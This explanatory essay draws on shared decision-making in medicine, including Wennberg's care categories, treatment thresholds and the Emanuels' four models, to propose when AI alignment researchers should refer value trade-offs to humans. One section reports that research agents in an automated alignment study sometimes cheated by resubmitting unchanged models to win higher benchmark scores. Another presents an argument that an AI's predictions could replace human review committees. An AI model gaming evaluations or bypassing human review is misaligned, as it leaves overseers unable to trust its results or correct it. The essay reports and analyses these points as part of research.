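# Preference-sensitive decisions and shared decision-making in medicine as a model for when AI researchers should refer choices to humans

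## Medicine's three kinds of care and the question about AI research

Health researchers classify medical treatments by how the decision to use them should be made. The decision should rest on the evidence when nearly everyone who qualifies for a treatment is better off with it. If the options trade one outcome against another, the patient should decide, because people differ over which outcome they mind more. The physician John Wennberg and his colleagues at Dartmouth Medical School arrived at this distinction by counting operations.

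*Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) describes differences in surgery between Boston and New Haven, two cities with similar populations and almost the same overall rate of surgery. Residents of New Haven were more than twice as likely as Bostonians to have coronary bypass surgery, and 50% more likely to have a hysterectomy. Bostonians were twice as likely to have an operation on the carotid arteries in the neck, and 50% more likely to have a hip replacement. Wennberg calls such differences *unwarranted variation* when neither illness nor patient preference explains them. He traced the differences between these two cities to the opinions of the doctors at each city's teaching hospitals.

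Wennberg (2005), in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, describes the work of J. Alison Glover, a British paediatrician who found in the 1930s that children in some school districts had their tonsils removed almost ten times as often as children in others. In one district, Hornsey, a new school health officer took over deciding which children needed the operation. Within a year the rate fell by a factor of ten, and it stayed low. Glover attributed the drop to the change of officer.

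Wennberg's group later mapped treatment across 306 American regions, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. They found unwarranted variation almost everywhere they looked and concluded that it came in three kinds with different causes.

### The three categories

*Effective care* is treatment of proven benefit with no substantial trade-off that depends on the patient's preferences, so nearly every eligible patient should get it, and doctors don't need to explore the patient's values first. Wennberg's example is the beta blocker, a drug that eases the load on the heart, for patients leaving hospital after a heart attack. He found that in the 37 regions containing the country's 50 top-ranked heart hospitals, the share of ideal candidates who got the drug ranged from under 40% to 83%. Wennberg and Peters (2002) reported in *Unwarranted Variations in the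 Quality of Health Care* that the range across all 306 regions was 5% to 92%. The problem here is underuse. Clinics can reduce it with registers of which patients are due for which treatments and with reminders for doctors, and Wennberg thought that insurers could help by paying for performance. The category depends on current evidence, so a new trial can move a treatment out of it.

*Preference-sensitive care* is treatment where two or more medically acceptable options exist and the choice should depend on what the patient values. A man with early prostate cancer can have surgery, radiation or watchful waiting, which means monitoring the cancer without treating it at once. Few trials had compared these options by 2002, and Wennberg and Peters described choosing surgery as a bet that it will lengthen the man's life by enough to be worth its known risks. Better evidence would improve his odds,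 but evidence can't always settle such a choice. For example, trials had already established that women with localised breast cancer survive equally well whether the surgeon removes the breast or only the tumour. A woman must still choose between losing the breast and having radiation with a higher chance that the cancer returns in the same place, and more medical evidence can't determine which of these she should mind more.

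In practice, where a woman lived had a good deal to do with which operation she had. In Elyria, Ohio, 48% of Medicare patients with early breast cancer had the breast-sparing operation, compared with 23% in Cleveland and 12% in Columbus. The trials Wennberg cites suggest that doctors' recommendations do not correspond reasonably closely to what informed patients want. If they did, he grants, it would be fair to debate whether women in Elyria simply wanted something different. He also cites a study by Hawker and colleagues in which only 14% of the arthritis patients whom doctors judged able to benefit from knee surgery said they wanted it. The problem in this category is therefore misuse, in which people get the treatment their doctor favours. The right rate is whatever informed patients would choose, and nobody can know it until someone informs them and lets them choose. Wennberg proposes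 doing this and paying doctors for it.

*Supply-sensitive care* is care whose frequency depends more on the local supply of doctors, beds and machines than on evidence or preference. Medical textbooks don't specify how often a person with heart failure should see a cardiologist. Doctors tend to fill their appointment books, so patients return about twice as often in regions with twice as many cardiologists. In the last six months of life, people in the lowest-rate regions had fewer than four specialist consultations each, while those in the highest-rate regions had 23. Wennberg attributes more than half of Medicare spending to supply-sensitive care. He judges much of it overuse, partly because a study by Elliott Fisher and colleagues found slightly higher death rates where care was more intensive. That study compared regions without randomly assigning patients, so it is weaker evidence than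 a trial. Wennberg proposes publishing figures for each hospital, rewarding efficient hospitals, holding the system accountable for its capacity and paying for ways to manage chronic illness outside hospital.

A remedy that suits one category of care can do harm in another, so whoever applies it has to know which kind they are dealing with. Bonuses and reminders get more heart patients onto a drug they need. The same bonuses for prostate surgery would lead more men to have an operation that some of them would have turned down if properly informed.

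### Shared decision-making and decision aids

In *shared decision-making*, clinician and patient share evidence and values and choose a treatment together. The clinician knows what tends to happen after each treatment, and the patient knows which of those results would be hard to live with. Ordinary informed consent requires less of both, since the doctor recommends a treatment and the patient agrees to it or refuses. Wennberg and Peters wanted American law to raise the standard for preference-sensitive care, so that doctors would have to invite patients to choose the treatment that best fit their own preferences. For effective care, they instead proposed a legal norm that virtually all patients in need should receive the treatment, regardless of local custom. They admitted that shared decision-making was still the exception in American practice.

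A *decision aid* is a leaflet, video or program that states the decision, gives the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the person clarify what matters to them. According to Wennberg, a good one gives current information about the condition and makes clear what is not yet known about outcomes. It also helps patients examine their own beliefs and preferences, and coaches them in weighing the options so that they can take a fuller part in the decision. By 2005 researchers had tested aids for breast cancer surgery, chest pain from coronary disease and back pain from damaged discs, and in most of these trials fewer patients then wanted the more invasive surgery.

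### Research that AI systems do on AI systems

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide it into the normative problem of which values a system should act on and the technical problem of how to make it act on them. *Automated alignment research* is alignment research that AI systems do themselves.

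The case for automating alignment research is mostly about time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that AI systems may soon speed up the building of more capable AI systems, and that safety work will not keep up if it still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce. He therefore wants AI systems that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He distinguishes this from hand-off, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in checking the quality or safety of the work. Without hand-off, an AI system could still do all the research while people monitored the results and intervened when they saw a problem. Anyone who wants that arrangement has to specify which choices should wait for a human decision.

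Carlsmith also sorts the research by how well people can check it. Some of it tries to move a number up or down. Some resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics expose mistakes. He calls the rest conceptual, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, or nearly so. He is fairly hopeful about automating the work that people can test, and much more worried about the conceptual part. His sorting differs from Wennberg's, because a question can be very hard to check without depending on anyone's preferences. Whether a given training method will produce a model that deceives its makers is a hard question, but it is a question of fact. The choice between the two breast cancer operations belongs to the patient, even though they are about as well studied as medicine gets.

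An August 2026 study from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is an example of current work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, leaks of private information and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents work on one failure in parallel. Each reads a survey of past research compiled by other agents, picks a training method and writes it up as a short paper before it has any results. Another copy of Claude reads the code and blocks methods that break the rules, for instance by training on the test questions. The agent then trains the small model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator scores the result on three to five benchmarks, standard tests of the misbehaviour,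 and the agent posts the score for the others to build on. The process continues for up to 48 hours.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. On the seven failures for which human researchers offered ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because each human had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Perhaps the most interesting result is that thirty runs that started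 from a human researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own.

Chen and colleagues, not the agents, chose which ten failures to fix. They picked failures that researchers had studied widely and that a model in public use might plausibly show. They also chose the benchmarks and settled the main trade-offs before any agent started. They scored each method by the geometric mean of its gains across benchmarks, which drops to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not make up for neglecting one benchmark with a large gain on another. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, however much it improved safety. In a further experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. Someone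 with other priorities might accept a few more needless refusals in return for a model that lies less.

In the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the verdict on each fix comes from "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The same sentence in the paper has "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible humans specified them. The authors suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine what the agents find. They limit the claim to failures that someone can already measure. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzier tasks, as Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

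### Which choices should an AI researcher refer?

*Escalation* means that an AI system refers a choice to humans instead of making it itself. The agents in the August study had little need to escalate because their instructions already covered the main trade-offs. Agents with broader assignments will probably face some trade-offs that their instructions don't cover. Suppose one of these agents discovers that test questions have leaked into its training data. There is one right thing to do, and no sensible supervisor would want the agent to wait for permission. Now suppose it finds a training method that halves the rate of deception but makes the model turn away more people with innocent medical questions. More experiments can measure both effects, but they can't determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one lie.

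Wennberg's categories suggest that such an agent should make decisions that correspond to effective care on its own. It should refer those that correspond to preference-sensitive care to the people responsible, setting out the options and their consequences as a good decision aid would. The AI system would then take the doctor's role as adviser, and the responsible humans would take the patient's role as decision-maker. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because a patient who chooses surgery also undergoes it, while the staff of an AI company choose on behalf of a great many people who will never hear of the decision.

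Nobody appears to have applied Wennberg's categories to AI research before. The comparison is a proposal that draws on separate literatures, and evidence for one part does not necessarily support the rest. Two studies come close. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) examines language models as advisers in medicine itself. All four model families it covers changed their recommendations when patients stated their values, but the families also leaned in different directions before patients had stated any. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests, among other things, whether AI assistants leave important life decisions to the user. In early trials the assistants did this so consistently that the researchers had to add reasons for the assistant to decide, such as the user's stress.

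*The greedy doctor problem*, a post on an alignment forum, uses doctor and patient to describe a different problem. Only the doctor can observe whether the patient is ill, the doctor may or may not diagnose truthfully, and the patient has to decide whether to pay. Shared decision-making assumes that this problem is already under control, because a patient can weigh the options only if the doctor has described them honestly.

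## The case for dividing decisions between experts and the people affected

The argument for leaving the evidence to the doctor and the values to the patient is that each knows more about their own part. A surgeon who has followed hundreds of men after prostate surgery can estimate how likely the next one is to become incontinent, but she can't tell from that experience how much he would mind, and more surgical training won't help her. He has a much better idea of how much he would mind, but he can't estimate the risk. If either of them decides alone, that person has to guess at part of what the decision depends on.

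In *Clinical decision making* (1990), the physician David Eddy divided a medical decision into two steps. The first is to estimate the outcomes of each option, which is largely a matter of fact. The second is to compare how desirable those outcomes are, which Eddy thought more personal and subjective. A decision can go wrong at either step. *The anatomy and pathology of clinical decision making* (2022), a blog post that quotes his article at length, gives his list of ways to get the patient's preferences wrong. Patients may misunderstand an outcome, or reach different conclusions when doctors present the same outcome differently. Doctors may not consult patients at all, or may project their own preferences onto them.

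Eddy wanted doctors to base decisions on outcomes that patients can experience and care about, to estimate those outcomes as accurately as the evidence allows, and to weigh them by the preferences of the people who will live with them. He accepted that some patients would rather delegate the decision, and wrote that the delegate must then understand that "the values he or she expresses will be projected onto patients". An AI company's staff are in roughly the delegate's position when they choose how a model should behave, except that the model's users never appointed them.

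In the strictest division, which ethicists call the informative model, the doctor supplies only facts and the patient supplies all the values. The case for dividing decisions needs only a weaker claim, that a person can be an expert on outcomes without being an expert on what those outcomes are worth to someone else.

### The treatment threshold

In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula that uses both kinds of knowledge. It applies when a doctor suspects a disease, has no further test to offer and must decide whether to treat. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the formula as one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but concedes that few doctors use it at the bedside.

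Call the probability that the patient has the disease p. The benefit B is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it. The harm C is how much worse off a healthy patient is for having had the treatment needlessly. Treating gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives the rule, which is to treat if

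p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that B is 4 and C is 1 for one patient, so the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. A second patient has the same symptoms and test results but counts the harm three times as heavily, perhaps because the drug causes tremors and he plays the violin for a living. His C is 3, so his threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. If the doctor puts the probability of disease at 0.30, the first patient should accept the treatment and the second should decline it, even though they agree on every fact.

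The doctor is the right person to estimate p and describe how the treatment affects sick and healthy people. But B and C measure how good or bad those effects are, and a doctor who sets them by her own values makes the patient's part of the decision for him, probably without noticing. Djulbegovic et al. criticize the original model for not explicitly accounting for the decision-maker's values. They also suspect that doctors use different thresholds, and that this explains some of the variation in medical practice.

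Their own version of the formula has a separate term for how much the patient minds the treatment's harm compared with the disease. They applied it to a trial in which patients who had already been treated for a blood clot for 6 or 12 months then took either the anticoagulant rivaroxaban or a placebo. Clots came back in 7.1% of the placebo group and 1.3% of the rivaroxaban group, a relative reduction of about 81%. They estimated that the drug increased the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. For a patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot without it is above 5.9% (4.8% divided by 0.812).

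Most patients in the cited research thought a bleed was about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold for taking the drug to 4.4%. But some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%, while others would accept no extra bleeding at all. Someone with a 5% risk of another clot should therefore take the drug if he has the typical preference, but decline it if he considers a bleed as bad as a clot.

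In the first three months after a clot, however, the risk of another is so high, and the drug prevents it so well, that Djulbegovic and colleagues say rational patients will always choose treatment unless there is an obvious reason against it, such as active bleeding. The same drug is thus effective care in the early months and preference-sensitive care later. Whoever sorts decisions into these two categories has to do it case by case rather than by drug.

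The example also shows how much the patient depends on the expert to set up the calculation correctly. In the original formula, p is the probability of having the disease. If a doctor treats a returning clot as both the disease and the outcome the drug prevents, she counts it twice, and the threshold comes out at 83% instead of 5.9%. Few patients could spot this error, even if they were clear about their own values.

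Others have doubted whether people can supply the numbers at all. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find it hard to measure how much they value an outcome. The model also assumes a single illness with a well-defined, effective treatment, and many patients have several illnesses. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi still recommend teaching such methods to medical students, partly because a formal analysis can show where two people disagree. Two doctors who disagree about p can look for better data, but if they disagree about C, better data on the disease won't help and they should probably ask the patient.

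### Choices that defeat the patient's own aims

One worry about giving patients the second step is that they will sometimes choose badly. *Physicians' Responsibility in the Face of Patients' Irrational Decisions* (Lagay, 2001) summarises a 1990 article on this problem by the bioethicist Dan Brock and the physician Steven Wartman. Brock and Wartman call a choice irrational if another available choice would better satisfy the patient's own aims and values. A man who wants a long and active life but refuses the operation that would save him has chosen irrationally in this sense.

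Brock and Wartman describe several ways this happens:

- Patients give too much weight to the near future, and refuse a painful procedure now that would spare them something much worse later.
- They believe that a bad outcome won't happen to them.
- They avoid a test or an operation out of fear, sometimes of what it will find.
- They make a choice that simply doesn't make sense to the doctor, which may reflect an unusual but firmly held value or may be the result of a treatable condition such as depression.

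Doctors can contribute to these mistakes by the way they frame the options, because people weigh a risk of loss more heavily than an equal chance of gain.

The doctor has a duty to try to persuade a patient to change an irrational decision, but must respect the decision if the patient is competent and persuasion fails. This answers the worry and keeps the division of decisions, because the doctor can tell a patient that he is making a mistake by his own standards without replacing his values with hers. In the threshold example, the violinist with a threshold of 0.43 would make such a mistake if he accepted treatment at a probability of 0.30.

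It can be hard to tell an irrational choice from one based on an unfamiliar value. A patient who refuses a painful procedure may be neglecting his future, or he may mind pain more than his doctor assumed. Lagay's summary sensibly recommends finding out the reason, but a doctor convinced that the patient is wrong may be too quick to conclude that he is irrational.

### The same arithmetic for a training recipe

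In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI system doing alignment research has developed two training recipes for a chatbot. For every 10,000 queries, Recipe A produces 4 harmful answers and 300 wrongful refusals (refusals to answer harmless questions). Recipe B produces 10 harmful answers and 120 wrongful refusals. Choosing A over B prevents 6 harmful answers but causes 180 more wrongful refusals.

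The *threshold weight* is the exchange rate between two outcomes at which two options are equally good. Here it is 180/6, or 30 refusals per harmful answer. People should choose A if they think one harmful answer is worse than 30 wrongful refusals, and B if they think it is less bad. The table shows the total harm from each recipe, measured in refusals, for someone who counts a harmful answer as equal to 10 refusals and for someone who counts it as equal to 50. It also includes a third recipe, C, discussed below.

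| Recipe | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals | Cost at a weight of 10 | Cost at a weight of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 300 | 340 | 500 |
| B | 10 | 120 | 220 | 620 |
| C | 4 | 110 | 150 | 310 |

A trade-off alone doesn't make the choice preference-sensitive. Reasonable weights must also fall on both sides of 30. If the harmful answers were working instructions for a poison, everyone responsible might put the weight in the thousands, and the AI system could adopt A without asking. If they were tasteless jokes, everyone might put it at 2 or 3, and B would win just as easily. The system should refer the choice when some reasonable people would say 10 and others 50. (All this supposes that people agree on which answers count as harmful, and they often don't.)

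Suppose the system then finds recipe C, with 4 harmful answers and 110 wrongful refusals. C has as few harmful answers as A and fewer refusals than either A or B, so it is the best of the three however anyone weighs harmful answers against refusals. Choosing C corresponds to effective care, and the system doesn't need to refer the decision to people. An AI system that can easily try more recipes should therefore do so before asking people to make a trade-off, since a better recipe may make the trade-off unnecessary.

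Better measurement can have the same effect. Suppose the tests covered too few queries to pin down either recipe's rate of harmful answers, so that A might prevent as few as 2 per 10,000 or as many as 12. The threshold weight could then be anywhere from 90 down to 15. If the people responsible hold weights between 40 and 80, they would all choose A at a threshold of 30, and the system would have nothing to refer. They would all choose B at 90 and split at 60. Poor evidence therefore makes more choices depend on values, and a larger test might reduce their number.

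McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found repeated reports that people are bad at expressing their preferences as explicit statements or numbers. The threshold weight makes this somewhat easier, because people only have to say whether one harmful answer is worse than 30 wrongful refusals, not give an exact figure. The system can also check what people say against what they choose, much as Brock and Wartman's doctor would. If a manager says that a harmful answer is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals and then picks B, the system should point out the conflict and let her reconsider.

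This arithmetic suits AI training better than it suits treating individual patients in one respect. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that a risk of 5% describes a group, and that nobody can know which patients in it will have the clot. Gouvernet and colleagues think this kind of analysis is easier to accept for decisions about populations than about individuals. A company that trains a chatbot is deciding for a population, and over millions of queries it will get something close to the rates it chose. But members of that population have different weights, and the formula doesn't help the company choose among them.

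### How much of the decision patients want

Dividing decisions this way would be less attractive if most patients didn't want their part. *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?* (Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber, 1996) tested whether they do by surveying 300 patients who were having an angiogram, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels, at a Toronto hospital. The questionnaire separated problem solving, defined as identifying the one right answer, from decision making, defined as selecting the most desired bundle of outcomes. Patients answered on a scale from 1 (the doctor alone does the task) to 5 (the patient alone does it).

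On problem solving, 98.4% of the scores were between 1 and 3, so patients almost always wanted the doctor to do the work or share it with them. On decision making, 78% of the scores were between 3 and 5, so patients mostly wanted to share the choice or make it themselves. These results largely fit what Eddy's account would lead us to hope for. However, a score of 3 means an equal share and counts towards both percentages, so the contrast is a little weaker than it looks. The figures show that few patients wanted to give up the choice of outcomes, but not that most wanted to make it alone.

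In three imagined cases, the patients gave the doctor more control over chest pain, where death was possible, than over urinary problems or fertility. One explanation is that nearly everyone wants to avoid dying, so the choice seemed to depend less on personal values. Another is that people having an angiogram have reason to worry about their hearts, and chest pain was closest to their own situation. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If people do give up more control as the stakes rise, that is a problem for anyone who hopes humans will keep making the most serious decisions about AI.

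Other surveys seem to contradict the Toronto result. In the 2002 American General Social Survey of 2,765 adults, 96% preferred that doctors offer them choices and ask their opinions, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Between 2003 and 2011, 21,754 inpatients at the University of Chicago's hospital completed a survey. Tak and colleagues, quoted in Wilke's *In Loco Parentis*, reported that 96.3% wanted information about their illness and treatment options, and 71.1% preferred to leave medical decisions to their physician. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites Arora and McHorney, who found that 69% of about 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions agreed with a statement about leaving "decisions about my medical care" to the doctor.

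The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. "Decisions about my medical care" covers both of Eddy's steps. A patient who wants the doctor to diagnose him and work out which drugs would help could reasonably agree with the statement, even if he would insist on choosing between surgery and watchful waiting himself. The answer scale matters too. According to The Hospitalist, the Chicago patients' answers ranged from "definitely agreed" to "definitely disagreed" with leaving decisions to the doctor. A patient who wanted an equal share had no obvious place on that scale, but in Toronto he could answer 3.

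Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that patients more often wanted a passive role when asked a general question than when asked about a specific treatment. *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making* surveyed 5,315 Americans with bowel or lung cancer about particular decisions on surgery, chemotherapy and radiation, and 58% preferred to share them. But these comparisons involve different groups of patients, who may have differed in other ways. A proper test would ask the same people both the general and the specific question.

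Question wording probably doesn't fully explain why many patients leave decisions to their doctors. The General Social Survey had separate questions about seeking information, discussing the options and making the final decision, and half of the respondents still preferred to leave the final decision to their doctors. Researchers in China drew similar distinctions in *Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision‐making*. Of the 328 cancer patients they surveyed, about 74% strongly preferred to take part in the deliberation, but only 37% strongly preferred to control the decision.

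Many patients seem to want the doctor to ask what matters to them and then decide, but they don't necessarily give up their veto. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, people with Parkinson's disease who wanted to delegate said they would still have to consent to the final decision. *Shared decision making in surgery*, a review, cites a study by Mendick and colleagues in which women with breast cancer wanted guidance because they didn't trust their own ability to decide. Discussing the options and being free to refuse gave them a sense of ownership over decisions the surgeon had made.

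These results support asking patients about their values more strongly than they support requiring every patient to make the choice. Patients are the best source of information about their own values, and nearly all of them want doctors to ask, but many would rather not make the decision themselves. AI research could use a similar arrangement, in which the people responsible say how much each consideration matters to them, let the AI system choose, and keep the power to refuse the result.

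### Technical and normative questions in alignment

Dale and Saad divide the alignment problem into technical questions, about what is the case or what would happen, and normative questions, about what is worth having or what ought to be done. They cite a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel for the distinction. McKinlay and colleagues found that writers on alignment often use it, and that researchers had given far more attention to the technical side. They also repeat Sutrop's warning that developers may assume the normative answers will follow once AI systems are capable enough, which would be like expecting a surgeon to learn what her patients value by getting better at surgery.

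Alignment researchers mostly use their distinction to divide the field into two problems that different people can work on, whereas Eddy's two steps both occur within a single decision. The choice between recipes A and B, for example, contains a technical question about how often each produces a harmful answer and a normative question about how many refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer. McKinlay and colleagues object that separating the two problems obscures how they interact. Philosophers working alone may produce theories too abstract to implement, and computer scientists working alone may implement a faulty version of an ethical theory.

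Whose values should count may depend on whom the decision affects. A patient's preferences settle the choice of operation largely because it is his body. Dale and Saad think there may similarly be nothing wrong with aligning a personal AI assistant to its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user. They reject this for a system that could shape the whole future of humanity, because that future should not depend on any one person's whims. For cases in between, such as systems that act for companies or democratic bodies, they consider it natural to combine the stakeholders' preferences.

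Dale and Saad doubt, however, that human preferences are always the right target, since some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor. The alternatives they list include values chosen by referendum or through elected delegates, and values derived from a moral theory. Preferences are easier to work with because social scientists already know how to measure them, but Dale and Saad point out that this doesn't make them the right target. The case for dividing decisions therefore shows that technical expertise doesn't settle normative questions, but not that an AI company's staff are the right people to settle them.

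Some alignment researchers argue more directly that people should stay involved because humans are by definition the source of information about human values. In their view, a value is a human value only if humans hold it. They accept that people can describe or apply their own values badly, for example when they are hurried or badly informed. But if no human would endorse an AI system's action, even after careful thought in the best conditions, then the action is not in line with human values, however well the system argues for it.

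One critic accepts the definition but denies that it makes consultation necessary. People's answers vary with context, and on reflection they sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. A committee that reviews an AI system's proposals is also a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its conclusions. The critic argues that if the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. He adds that real committees can be manipulated.

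The researchers reply that nobody can know whether the prediction is accurate without comparing it with what people actually conclude. They accept that people could be consulted less often once the system had passed that test, though the test would need repeating because values change and systems drift. This seems the stronger position for now. A doctor who had correctly guessed the wishes of her last hundred patients might reasonably ask the next one fewer questions, but she could only have learned that her guesses were correct by asking.

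## The case for experts and the people affected working out values together

A doctor can learn a patient's values by asking, but only if the patient already knows them. A woman who found out last week that she has breast cancer has probably never had to weigh losing a breast against a higher chance that the cancer comes back, so she has no numbers to give her doctor for the treatment formula. Some ethicists conclude that doctor and patient can't simply divide such a decision between them, and have to work out the patient's values together.

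Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, suggest that people lack answers because they depend on others for the content of their values, much as they do for facts. A Catholic may believe that God is three persons in one and leave it to theologians to say what that means. Someone can likewise be sure he values equality but have only a vague idea of what it requires. When his values conflict, he works out what they require by watching and talking to people he trusts.

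Research on end-of-life care fits this account. *Nudges and hard choices* (Raskoff, 2022) cites work by Halpern and colleagues in which seriously ill patients were more likely to choose the kind of care that a form set as the default. None changed their choice when the researchers later told them about the default.

### Four models of doctor and patient

In 1992 Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship, which differ mainly in what the doctor assumes about the patient's values. Their example is a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimetre breast tumour that has not spread. She can have the whole breast removed, or have only the tumour removed and then receive radiation.

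A *paternalistic* doctor assumes that some values are objective and that the patient shares them, so he can work out what is best for her and needs only her agreement. An *informative* doctor supplies only the facts, assuming that the patient has fixed values and knows what they are.

An *interpretive* doctor assumes that the patient's values are vague and perhaps in conflict. Like a counsellor, he helps her work out what she cares about and which treatment fits it, without judging her values. A *deliberative* doctor assumes that her values can change through discussion. Like a friend or teacher, he tells her which health-related values he thinks deserve more weight, and he may try to persuade her but not coerce her.

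The Emanuels argued that much of what people called shared decision-making was actually the informative model, because doctor and patient "shared" the decision only by each doing a separate part of it. This criticism applies to Eddy's two steps if the patient has to already know her preferences when she arrives. It applies less well to Wennberg, who wanted decision aids to help patients examine their own beliefs.

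They preferred the deliberative model, partly because of how they understood autonomy. In their view, a person who gets whatever she happens to want is not yet fully autonomous, because autonomy includes asking whether those wants are worth having. They also thought a good doctor should recommend a treatment, give reasons for it, and promote health-related values as well as serve the values a patient already holds.

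The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe takes a similar view in *What is Clinical Medicine?* (Blog of the APA, 2025). He thinks that doctors have authority on health-related values and patients have authority on their own values, so the two can deliberate as equals. His example is Diane, a leukaemia patient who refused treatment although it gave her a 25% chance of survival. Her doctor, Timothy Quill, had seen her overcome alcoholism and depression and expected her to change her mind, but after several meetings he changed his own. The case is a good answer to the suspicion that deliberation is only a polite way of getting patients to agree, though most doctors haven't known their patients for years, as Quill had known Diane.

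Deliberation has other drawbacks. It takes time and skill, and a patient may find it hard to stand up to a doctor who argues for a treatment, even when the final decision is hers. Some people might avoid seeing a doctor if they expected an argument.

### Problems that weighing options doesn't solve

The Emanuels still pictured a patient choosing from a set of treatments. In *Purposeful SDM*, Hargraves, Montori and colleagues (2019) argue that the purpose of shared decision-making is to respond well to the patient's problem, and that weighing options is only one way to do it. They distinguish four situations: uncertain harms and benefits, conflict within or between people, circumstances that make no sense to the people in them, and a transition such as the approach of death. A companion article, *Beyond involvement* (2019), gives a case for each.

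Helen's antidepressant hasn't worked. She and her doctor use a decision aid to compare the alternatives, and they choose another drug. Weighing alternatives works well here because they both know the problem and the options.

Phil has type 2 diabetes, and a measure of his blood sugar has risen from 6.9% to 8.3% in three months. His doctor talks with him rather than going straight to comparing drugs, and learns that he is eating badly because he is anxious. His rent is about to nearly double, and he is caring for a daughter who lost the use of her legs in a car accident. They decide to leave his diet and blood sugar alone for now, and the doctor arranges for him to see a social worker about financial help and housing. They have found the most useful option by working through the problem together, and it wasn't on any list when they started.

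In the third case, a woman from a country where nearly all births are by caesarean is considering a vaginal birth in her new country. She wants incompatible things and is unsure who she wants to be, so the doctor helps her negotiate between her desires. In the fourth, a family is deciding whether to continue life support. *Beyond involvement* warns that a list of pros and cons could be cruel to some families, who need to talk about what matters and how the person's life should end.

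The article suggests that doctors have been slow to adopt shared decision-making because its tools mostly support weighing. A systematic review it cites found that doctors often said shared decision-making didn't apply because of the patient's characteristics or the clinical situation. But doctors who dislike the practice might give the same reasons, and four well-chosen cases can't show how often weighing is the wrong method. The article also acknowledges a harder question: "how would I recognize a good shared decision when I saw one?"

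An AI system doing alignment research could make the mistake that Phil's doctor avoided. Suppose the managers of a chatbot ask it to choose between recipes A and B, and it responds by asking them to weigh 180 extra refusals against 6 harmful answers. If it had asked why they were worried about refusals, it might have learned that nearly all the complaints came from one pharmacy's website, where a badly written instruction was causing them. The managers could correct that instruction without making the chatbot less safe.

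### Choices where neither option is better

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that some choices stay open even when the person isn't missing any facts. In these *hard choices*, the options can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang calls such options *on a par*. Usually each is better in some respects and they are roughly as good overall, as with becoming a physician or an architect, or living in the country or the city.

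Raskoff, who applies the idea to medicine, describes a test for telling a hard choice from a tie. If you valued two careers exactly equally, a 1% rise in the salary of one would make you prefer it. If you are still torn after the rise, you didn't value them equally.

The test also works on the two recipes. A manager who found A and B exactly equal would be treating one harmful answer as equivalent to 30 wrongful refusals. Cutting A's wrongful refusals from 300 to 290 would then make A the better recipe for her. If the cut doesn't help her decide, she has no exact rate of exchange between the two harms, and she will have to make one up if an adviser presses her for it.

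The manager may have a rate and not know it yet, or "harmful answer" may be too vague a term to weigh. Chang thinks that neither ignorance nor vagueness explains hard choices, because flipping a coin is permissible in cases of ignorance or vagueness, and nobody should flip a coin over whether to have children. This argument isn't decisive, because a person who didn't know which of two lives would be better for her would also be reluctant to flip a coin, and would probably try to find out more. The disagreement has only a limited effect on what an adviser should do. If the cause may be ignorance, the adviser should offer more information first, but if the manager is still torn, the choice should go to people whichever explanation is right.

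Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which reports a talk Chang gave in February 2025, says people respond to a hard choice in one of two ways. They can *commit*, putting themselves behind some feature of an option and so giving themselves a new reason to prefer it, or they can *drift*, choosing an option without standing behind it. A woman who commits to a life with Harry makes him the best partner for her, but if she drifts into the relationship, he is merely on a par with Tom and Dick.

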